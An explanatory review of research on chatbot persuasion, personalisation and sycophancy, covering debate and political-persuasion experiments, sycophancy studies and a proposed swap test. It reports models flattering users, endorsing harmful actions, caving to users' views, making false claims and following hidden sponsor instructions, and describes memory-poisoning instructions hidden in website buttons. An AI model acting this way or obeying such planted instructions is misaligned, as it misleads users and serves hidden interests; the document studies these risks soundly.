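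Participants who debated GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a human without the facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this effect is smaller than it sounds. When GPT-4 with the facts and a human without them were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the facts didn't make human debaters significantly more persuasive.

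The proper test of tailoring compares GPT-4 with the facts directly against GPT-4 without them, rather than relying on the gap between 81.2% and 21.9%. The original article reported a significant difference in this test, but in an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues explain that they had made a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but it doesn't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

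Other early results also conflicted. In a political experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompts and had it write messages on prominent issues. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones. This account comes from a summary in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working version of the debate study. Argyle (2025) likewise found that neither microtargeting nor conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

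*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven sub-studies in which ChatGPT wrote advertisements, political appeals and health messages to fit people's psychological traits, such as personality or moral values. The tailored messages influenced attitudes and intentions more than untailored ones did.

### A test large enough to find a small effect

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether tailoring, among other factors, makes a chatbot more persuasive. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A model tried to persuade participants of a particular position, and they rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group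 that had no persuasive conversation.

They tailored the models in three ways. The simplest method added the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it to the prompt. The second trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details about the participant. The third used a separate model to pick, from several candidate replies, the one it predicted would best persuade that participant. On average, tailoring made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive, and no method added more than one point. The table compares this effect with those of other changes.

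| Change | Added persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply predicted to be most persuasive (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

These figures have different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but tailoring clearly has the smallest effect. The instruction to use facts raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which means presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

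The more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be, but many of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

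*Just the Facts* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on conspiracy beliefs. A chatbot that could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief less than the standard version did. One that had facts but no instruction to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version.

### Why the results differ

The results of the debate study and the British experiments are compatible. Only 150 debates took place under each combination of opponent and information, so Salvi and colleagues' corrected range includes small effects as well as large ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a gain of less than half a point.

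The studies also differed in how much the models could write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. A model that makes twenty claims has a good chance of including one that appeals to the person, even without personal information. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

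People also reveal personal information during a conversation. Someone who explains why she opposes a policy tells the model which objections to address, so even the "untailored" models could tailor their later replies. The 0.43 points measure the gain from giving models information about participants beyond what the conversation revealed.

The kind of personal information may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that many demographic experiments change only the context of a message, such as by choosing an example that fits the recipient's background. That can make her more likely to read it carefully. Her personality or moral values might be more useful for predicting which argument would convince her. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring works best and by how much, because a model with personal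 information has more options than one without.

However, personal information doesn't always help a chatbot choose better arguments. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a chatbot that personalised its debating arguments was less persuasive than a simple one, while a system that combined personalisation with statistics was the most persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one study, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. So a chatbot that has wrongly guessed its user's age or religion could become less persuasive by using the guess.

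### Chatbots against professional persuaders

A small effect from tailoring doesn't show how well a model persuades compared with someone who argues for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 and gave the debaters paid time to prepare.

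The AI models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. The models were again told to focus on information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

The researchers then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them, and limited the AI to human speed and message length. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as it was. This is strong evidence that speed and volume gave the AI its advantage. The human results also support this, since persuaders who said they had relied on stories, careful listening or their partner's values did no better than those who said they had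 relied on facts.

In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. It is less certain that facts are the best way to change behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that information-heavy conversations are less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions. Tailoring could matter more for changing behaviour than for changing opinions.

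The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Lasting change may require repeated persuasion, and an assistant that people use every day has repeated opportunities to persuade them.

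### Long acquaintance

A chat assistant with memory may have far more information about its user than GPT-4 had about its debating opponents, including desires and goals like those Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memory entries. Few experiments have tested what a model can do with such information over time.

*Tailored to you* (2026) compared three chatbots over several sessions. One used memory, another used a profile from a survey, and a control version used neither. Users rated all three as more competent over time. Personalisation didn't affect those ratings, how appropriate users found the replies, or how much they regretted sharing information or the decisions they made during the study. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people don't automatically think more highly of a chatbot that knows them. But these results don't show whether personalisation made the chatbots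 more persuasive, since someone can change her mind without rating the chatbot any differently.

The best evidence on longer-term persuasion comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

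The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

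The covert chatbot argued against each user's view, so it was already using the most relevant fact about them. It seems to have struggled because it had few chances to argue. However, the experiment covered only one economic policy. A chatbot could be more persuasive if it raised the subject itself, or if a user asked for advice on something they had no opinion about, such as which insurance to buy.

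Developers could also build systems that learn how to persuade a particular person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory that records which strategies have worked on a user, why they worked and what the user has conceded. The researchers tested it on dialogues spanning several years. The results show that a model can use such a record to write tailored arguments. They do not show how much more those arguments would influence a real user.

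### Who gives the instructions

How persuasive a chatbot is seems to depend more on its instructions than on what it knows about the user. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model told to argue for one side moved people's opinions considerably, while an ordinary informational conversation with it had no detectable effect. Developers control these instructions and can let advertisers pay to influence them.

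*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers toward sponsored products. When the chatbot only included these products among its results, about 27% of participants chose one, not much more than with a conventional search page. The figure rose to 61% when the researchers gave the chatbot an instruction, which participants didn't see, to persuade people to choose sponsored products. Participants valued these products at least as much as other participants valued theirs, so they don't seem to have chosen them reluctantly. A company that earns money from each sale has an obvious reason to give its chatbot a similar instruction.

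Evidence is mixed on whether labels protect people from persuasion. Marking products as sponsored and warning participants about promotion reduced the share who chose a sponsored product, but only to 55.5%. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested 1,500 people on British policy issues, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The chatbot in that experiment represented a political campaign, and people may be more suspicious of campaigns than of shopping assistants.

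Outside companies can also try to influence an assistant without its developer's permission. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in website buttons that offer an AI summary. Clicking the button sends the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. This is a count of attempts and doesn't show how often assistants stored the instructions or acted on them.

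This kind of memory poisoning exploits a feature built for tailoring but needs no information about the user, since the planted instruction can be the same for everyone. The user's trust in tailored advice could still make it more effective. If her assistant recommends a company because of a planted memory, she may assume the choice reflects her preferences.

Political groups have similar incentives. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. Such messages can persuade people without a detailed profile of them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Simon cites an estimate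 that AI would cost campaigns $48–75 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

That saving would be useful but would hardly transform campaigning, because campaigns must still get voters to read and reply. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. Covert campaigns would be hard to detect, so a lack of evidence doesn't rule them out.

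Developers can also decide whether their models deceive people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Users are poor at protecting themselves from deception. In the experiments with expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

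### What a profile still adds

Most of the persuasion in these experiments came from long, fast replies full of claims, which a model can write without knowing anything about the user. Banning chatbots from using personal data would therefore leave much of the risk of manipulation in place. Limits on hidden instructions and false claims would address more of that risk.

Experiments that randomly assign people to conversations leave out one of the main uses of personal data, choosing whom to persuade. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move the average participant by 15.9 points and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because people who disagree have more room to move. Still, a campaign that knew who disagreed, and which of them might vote, could concentrate on those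 people without changing its message.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the most exploitative kind of tailoring. Age, party and an explanation of one's views on housing policy give a persuader little to exploit. But a chatbot's memory might record that a user is newly bereaved, in debt or afraid of losing her job. An average over thousands of ordinary participants could hide a serious effect on a few people like her. Researchers could hardly test this directly, since they would have to tell a model to exploit a vulnerable person.

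Finally, tailoring may give a chatbot more chances to persuade even if it doesn't strengthen each argument. Simon considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once they are listening. An assistant that remembers a user's family, work and worries gives her a reason to return, and it already has her attention when she asks what to buy or how to vote.

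## What do mirrored answers do to users and to shared facts?

An assistant can change what people think even if nobody has told it to persuade them. Agreeing with a user who is wrong may make her more confident in her mistaken belief, and agreeing with millions of users who hold opposing views may leave them with fewer facts in common. Researchers have tested the effect on individuals in experiments, but much of the debate about the effect on the public rests on simulations and theory.

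Most of these experiments didn't give the chatbot a stored profile of the user. Researchers either told it to agree with people or let it respond to what they typed. The results therefore show how mirrored answers affect users, but not how often tailoring produces such answers.

### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former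 supervisor's signature onto some work.

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average gap in percentage points, because a relative increase over the forum's 0% would be meaningless. The AIs tested included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, so newer models may do better.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined they had behaved like one of four forum posters and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much sycophantic replies changed people's ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with critical ones.

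| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the woman with the ageing grandmother had quarrelled with her brother over who should do the caring, a chatbot could make reconciliation less likely just by never asking how he saw it.

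Neither the style of the reply nor its label significantly changed these effects. People trusted the same words less when they thought an AI had written them, but the words influenced them just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and included no neutral reply, so part of each gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than from agreement making them more stubborn. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side. It reports harm to people's relationships over time.

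Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often called the model "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. These results, like the Meta study's exception for morals and relationships, suggest that training on users' ratings could increase sycophancy on the questions where people most need a second opinion.

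### More extreme and more certain

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a version that had no special instructions, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

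Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeable one did the opposite. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to use them. They also saw them as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that users are poor judges of whether an assistant is neutral.

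The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which sycophantic chatbots usually combine. Some versions gave people one-sided facts, while others validated or challenged them without giving any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, and the validation accounted for people's enjoyment.

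A company could remove the compliments from its assistant's replies but still let a user's profile influence which facts they include. The assistant would sound more sober, but the selection of facts, which does most to change opinions, would still be tailored to the user.

### How true examples can mislead

Selected facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They imagine a user who has seen some evidence, d₀, and believes various hypotheses to different degrees. She tells a chatbot one of them, and it replies with a new example, d₁. She then revises her belief in each hypothesis, h, using Bayes' rule:

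p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Suppose a user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. After she sees an example, her new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to her old belief multiplied by the probability of seeing that example if the hypothesis were true. If the examples come from the real process she is trying to understand, she will get closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses examples that fit the hypothesis she mentioned. She doesn't know this, so she treats them as independent evidence.

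Suppose a hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers are allowed, and the user has seen 2-4-6. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two". Suppose also that 100 sets fit the first rule and 10 of those also fit the second. She suggests the narrower rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. That set would have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrower rule but only 1 in 100 under the broader one, so her confidence in the narrower rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%.

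If the real rule is "even numbers", both examples were correct, but she is now almost certain of something false. A randomly chosen set of even numbers would have exposed her mistake nine times out of ten.

Batista and Griffiths prove that such a chatbot leaves the average belief across users unchanged. In this example, half the users would suggest the narrower rule and become more confident in it. The other half would suggest the broader rule, and most of them would see a set that rules out the narrower one. The average belief in the narrower rule would still be 50%, so users as a group would be no closer to the truth, even though most would feel they had learned something.

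To test this, the researchers had 557 people play the number game with GPT-5.1. The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, people saw a set, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the five groups.

| How the chatbot chose new sets | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
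| Sets that confirmed the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Sets that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In the fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule. The default model had no instruction to agree with anyone, but it affected people in much the same way as the version set up to confirm their guesses. Most people in the last row still had the wrong rule and were right to doubt it, so their large fall in confidence isn't a harm.

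The number game has low stakes, and people may hold political beliefs more firmly than a guess about numbers. People who saw random sets were also much more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes for GPT-5.1's matching examples, including training on human ratings and treating a guess as a request for such an example. Whatever the cause, a user who asks a chatbot to help test an idea may get examples that support it.

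### What users bring to the conversation

People also bias the information they receive by asking one-sided questions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether chatbots make this worse than web search does. In an echo chamber, people mostly encounter views like their own. In the first of two experiments, 115 people researched universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a conventional search page, and others used a chatbot that either did or didn't show its sources. Everyone then wrote a short essay.

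All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. People who used a chatbot still asked more biased questions than those who used the search page. In the second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made the questions even more biased.

Asking a one-sided question doesn't necessarily make someone's opinion more extreme, and chatbots have changed a lot since this study. But the experiment shows that an echo chamber can begin to form even when the underlying documents are balanced, so giving an assistant better sources wouldn't fully solve the problem.

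A chatbot that starts out disagreeing with the user may not keep disagreeing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) asked 266 people to each consider one of 50 topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began by opposing their view. One group's version was personalised with their demographic details, a short self-description and their opinions. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web.

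On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed in either direction by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, which had no chatbot, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. The debates therefore added little to the change. GPT-4o's position changed by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. The gap between person and model narrowed in about 80% of debates, and in two-thirds of those the model moved more than the person.

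The model began on the opposite side, so it had more room to move towards the user than away. The shift still matters, because someone who wants a chatbot to test her views may find that it stops opposing her within a few messages. Both sides were most likely to shift after the user told a personal story, which fits Kelley and Riedl's finding that invented anecdotes made a model give up its position. Participants did not find the personalised version significantly more sycophantic than the standard one.

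### What it would take to lose common facts

Fragmentation is the loss of shared facts when different groups receive different information. Chatbots can cause it only if their answers to groups with different views state or leave out different facts, and people rely on those answers instead of sources they would otherwise have shared.

Answers clearly can differ between groups, though the average difference was small in the Princeton audit of real ChatGPT accounts.

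There is less evidence that chatbots give different users different facts. The models that Fu and colleagues tested left out one side's case more often when they had information about the user's identity, and *AI Pandering* found that chatbots' confidence in the same facts varied with the user. Timoneda's results on climate change were more reassuring. Leaving out facts is probably a greater danger than making them up. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment and the number game suggest that a one-sided selection of facts is enough to make people overconfident.

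Reliance is the hardest to establish, because people who use a chatbot may still use other sources. The highest estimate of how many American adults have used AI for election information is 40%, but that would include people who asked one question and otherwise followed the same news as their neighbours.

The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A user who asks ChatGPT about a tariff instead of watching a partisan channel may end up with more facts in common with her opponents, even if the answer leans slightly her way. She may end up with fewer if she would otherwise have read an encyclopaedia.

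### The case that chatbots moderate

The most prominent case that chatbots will reduce polarisation is Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026). Its opening argument, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), is that the printing press and TikTok let more people publish and amplified radical voices, while radio and television, which were expensive to run, favoured elites and experts. Burn-Murdoch expects chatbots to resemble radio and television.

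To test this, he simulated conversations on 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans' political views. According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users. Half the users came with no information about their politics, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs.

On average, all the chatbots moved people away from the most extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left, and Grok nudged them towards the centre-right. Most users moved slightly in the chatbot's direction, but hardliners on the chatbot's side moved back towards the centre. The same happened when the chatbots had information about the user's leanings.

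This is compatible with the finding in *AI Pandering* that chatbots usually converged towards their users, because Burn-Murdoch measured where the conversation led the user rather than how the chatbot moved. Suppose opinions run from −5 on the left to +5 on the right, and a chatbot with a default position of 0 talks to a user at +4. If the chatbot moves to +2 to accommodate her, it has mirrored her, but it is still more moderate than she is and may draw her towards the centre.

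The same arithmetic is less reassuring for moderates. If a chatbot knows only that a user is conservative and moves its answer to +2, a conservative at +1 will get an answer more extreme than her own view. Tailoring by label could therefore make some moderates more extreme while making hardliners less so, and an average over hardliners alone wouldn't reveal this.

The analysis has met strong criticism. UnHerd (2026) called it "at best, questionable", and Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reject the idea that AI will be an antidote to polarisation. The analysis's main weakness is that its users were simulated. A language model playing a hardliner may be persuaded by a sensible argument more easily than a real hardliner would be. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, real people hardly changed their views.

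There is some evidence that chatbots can moderate real people's views. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants on a platform built for research on public deliberation. Compared with activities such as reflective writing or having an AI correct their grammar, conversations in which the AI prompted people to set out arguments supporting a position made extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health significantly more moderate. Ordinary assistants mostly answer questions instead of asking people to explain themselves, so they may not have the same effect.

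### When hopes and beliefs diverge

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when political mirroring does the most damage. In the model, an AI advises a person and has better information than she does about some fact that affects her interests. The AI gives weight both to accuracy and to how well off she thinks she is. A chatbot trained on users' ratings might behave roughly this way, since users can only reward the benefits they perceive.

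The AI has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user wants to believe. The tilt adds a political slant and makes the advice less responsive to the facts.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a tariff's effect on wages can be anything from −4 (a large fall) to +4 (a large rise). An honest AI reports the true number, while one that tilts its answers toward the user's views halves that number, then adds 2 if the user supports the tariff or subtracts 2 if the user opposes it.

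| True effect on wages | Supporter is told | Opponent is told |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 |
| +4 | +4 | 0 |

A supporter who knows about the slant subtracts the 2. But the worst and best news differ by only four points instead of eight, so ordinary variation in the AI's wording can hide more of the difference. She isn't misled on average, but she still learns less than she would from an honest adviser.

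In Egorov and Sonin's model, polarisation arises when users underestimate the AI's incentive to slant its answers and so mistake the slant for information. If wages have fallen sharply, the trusting supporter believes that nothing has happened, while the trusting opponent believes that wages have fallen sharply. Both consulted the same AI about the same event, and they disagree about a fact only because they wanted different things to be true.

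They also find that better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need help may get the worst answers. Greater sophistication can help people interpret what the AI tells them, but it can also make the AI's messages worse.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the distortion matters most for people whose preferences and prior beliefs diverge. It is milder for people who want something to be true and already believe it, which is surprising because the usual worry is that echo chambers trap these people.

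The same reassurance can affect two supporters of the tariff differently. The first already believes that the tariff raised wages, so telling her this gives her little extra pleasure and hardly changes her beliefs. The second hopes that it raised wages but suspects that it didn't. Reassurance would please her much more, which gives the AI a stronger incentive to provide it, and if she trusts the answer, her beliefs would change more. The answer could also change what she does, for example if she had planned to vote against the tariff because of her doubts.

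A label such as "conservative" usually signals both what a user wants and what she believes, so tests that use only labels may miss the cases that matter most. Egorov and Sonin suggest varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately. For example, researchers can tell a chatbot that a user hopes a tariff worked but doubts that it did, then try the other combinations. The tariff's actual effect on wages is the same in every test, so the pattern of answers can show how closely the chatbot follows the facts.

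The model shows what would follow if an AI had this incentive, but not how strong the incentive is in real assistants. On most subjects, raters in the Meta study only slightly favoured replies that inappropriately agreed with users, which suggests the incentive may often be weak.

### If everyone hears the same voice

A weaker tendency to mirror users would reduce the risk of fragmentation but increase the risk that a few models give everyone much the same answers. Burn-Murdoch's results illustrate both effects. If chatbots draw hardliners on the left and right towards similar positions, polarisation falls and the range of opinion narrows. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all pushed people towards the centre-left by similar amounts.

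Uniform answers are useful when correct, but they also spread mistakes widely, and users can't find a mistake by comparing answers if they all get the same one. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, which draws on an experiment in Japan, describes one way this could happen. News organisations increasingly block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, while some campaign websites allow them. Models then treat the campaigns' claims as neutral information, and their tendency to avoid appearing biased makes them more likely to repeat those claims than to evaluate them.

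For short factual questions, uniform answers currently look like a greater risk than mirrored ones. In the Princeton audit, information about the user made little difference to ChatGPT's answers, so any error in its default answer would have reached supporters of both parties. Mirroring seems to be a greater risk in long conversations where users argue for their views, because they are more likely to want agreement and less likely to check answers that provide it.

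The two risks also call for different remedies. People can agree on what a tariff did to wages and still disagree about whether it was worthwhile. An assistant would therefore do little harm if it gave everyone the same well-supported facts and helped users with different values draw different conclusions from them. It would do more harm if it gave everyone the same political recommendation but adjusted its stated confidence in the evidence to suit each user.

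Fragmentation could happen without any tailoring. If conservatives preferred Grok and liberals preferred ChatGPT, the two groups would get different answers even if each chatbot treated all its users alike. Burn-Murdoch used YouGov data to account for such preferences and still found that chatbots had a moderating effect, but this could change if more people chose their assistants by party.

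## Can an assistant adapt to its user without changing the substance?

An assistant could give everyone the same well-supported facts and still adapt its tone and examples to each user. To check whether it does, a tester can run a swap test, asking the same question under two user profiles and comparing the answers. The facts, estimates and strongest evidence against the user's likely view must stay the same, while the wording, examples and order may differ.

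Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, express a similar requirement as a formula. Two prompts, x and x′, are identical except for the person they describe. Y is the model's answer, and H(Y) is what matters in it, such as its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and supporting information. (They also include tone, which a swap test allows to vary.) For every possible content h:

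p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

The formula means that any given content should be about as likely for one person as for the other. It uses probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same question. A tester therefore needs several answers for each profile, as in the Princeton audit, and should count only differences larger than chance would produce.

The choice of profiles also affects what a test can show. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which assistants search the web to answer questions about American elections. Just before the question, the researchers insert a hidden memory that the user is a Republican, a Democrat, a college professor or a real estate broker, or they insert nothing. If the answers given to the broker differ from those given with no memory as much as the answers given to the Republican do, the cause may be the presence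 of a memory rather than the user's party.

### A farmer and a student

Suppose a government has put a tariff on imported steel, and two people ask, "Is the steel tariff working?" One person's profile describes a conservative soybean farmer, and the other's describes a progressive university student.

Suppose also that the best evidence, invented for this example, is as follows. The tariff raised steel prices by about 8%, with a plausible range of 5% to 11%. Steelmakers hired 4,000 people, while firms that use steel probably cut about 6,000 jobs. Another country retaliated by taxing soybeans. Supporters of the tariff argue that without it, the country would depend on a rival for steel in wartime.

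| Difference | Farmer's answer | Student's answer | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The cost of a grain silo | The cost of a bicycle | Yes, if neither exaggerates the overall effect |
| Order | Starts with soybean exports | Starts with shop prices | Yes, if both answers cover both |
| Wording | "Input costs" | "What manufacturers pay for materials" | Yes |
| Practical detail | How soybean growers can claim compensation | None | Yes |
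| Estimate | Steel prices rose "by 5% or more" | Steel prices rose "by up to 11%" | No |
| Confidence | The job cuts are "disputed" | The job cuts are "well established" | No |
| Omission | Leaves out the job cuts | Leaves out the hiring | No |
| Opposing case | Gives the wartime argument in full | Mentions only "patriotic feeling" | No |
| Verdict | "Yes, it's working" | "No, it has failed" | No |

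The two estimates are easy to miss because both are true. The compensation scheme is relevant because the farmer grows soybeans, so a progressive soybean farmer should hear about it too.

The profiles don't show which side each person is on. The farmer may oppose the tariff because it hurts his exports, and the student may support it for the steelworkers' sake. If the assistant gives both of them the best evidence for and against the tariff, it doesn't have to guess their views.

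A wrong answer can pass the test. An assistant that told both users that steel prices had fallen would pass even if prices had risen, so a tester also has to check the answers against the evidence.

### Emphasis, omission and values

Two answers can contain the same facts but emphasise different ones. The farmer's might spend four sentences on the steelmakers' hiring and one on the job cuts, while the student's does the reverse. A checklist of facts would miss this difference. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that research on personalisation has rarely varied an assistant's manner of speaking separately from how it frames an argument, so there is little evidence on which of the two influences people.

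Emphasis can also affect the structure of an answer. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles in different political personas. On its main topics, GPT-5-mini's articles about the same subject shared only 2–6% of their section headings across personas. The left-leaning persona mentioned more progressive figures, and the conservative one more established institutional figures. These personas were assigned to the models, so a user's profile may have a smaller effect.

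Omission is easier to measure if the tester lists the important facts beforehand and checks each answer for them. But every short answer leaves something out, and a user profile can change an answer's length. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), adding one cut a model's replies to about half their usual length. The tester can ask for answers of equal length, though this could hide omissions that real users would encounter.

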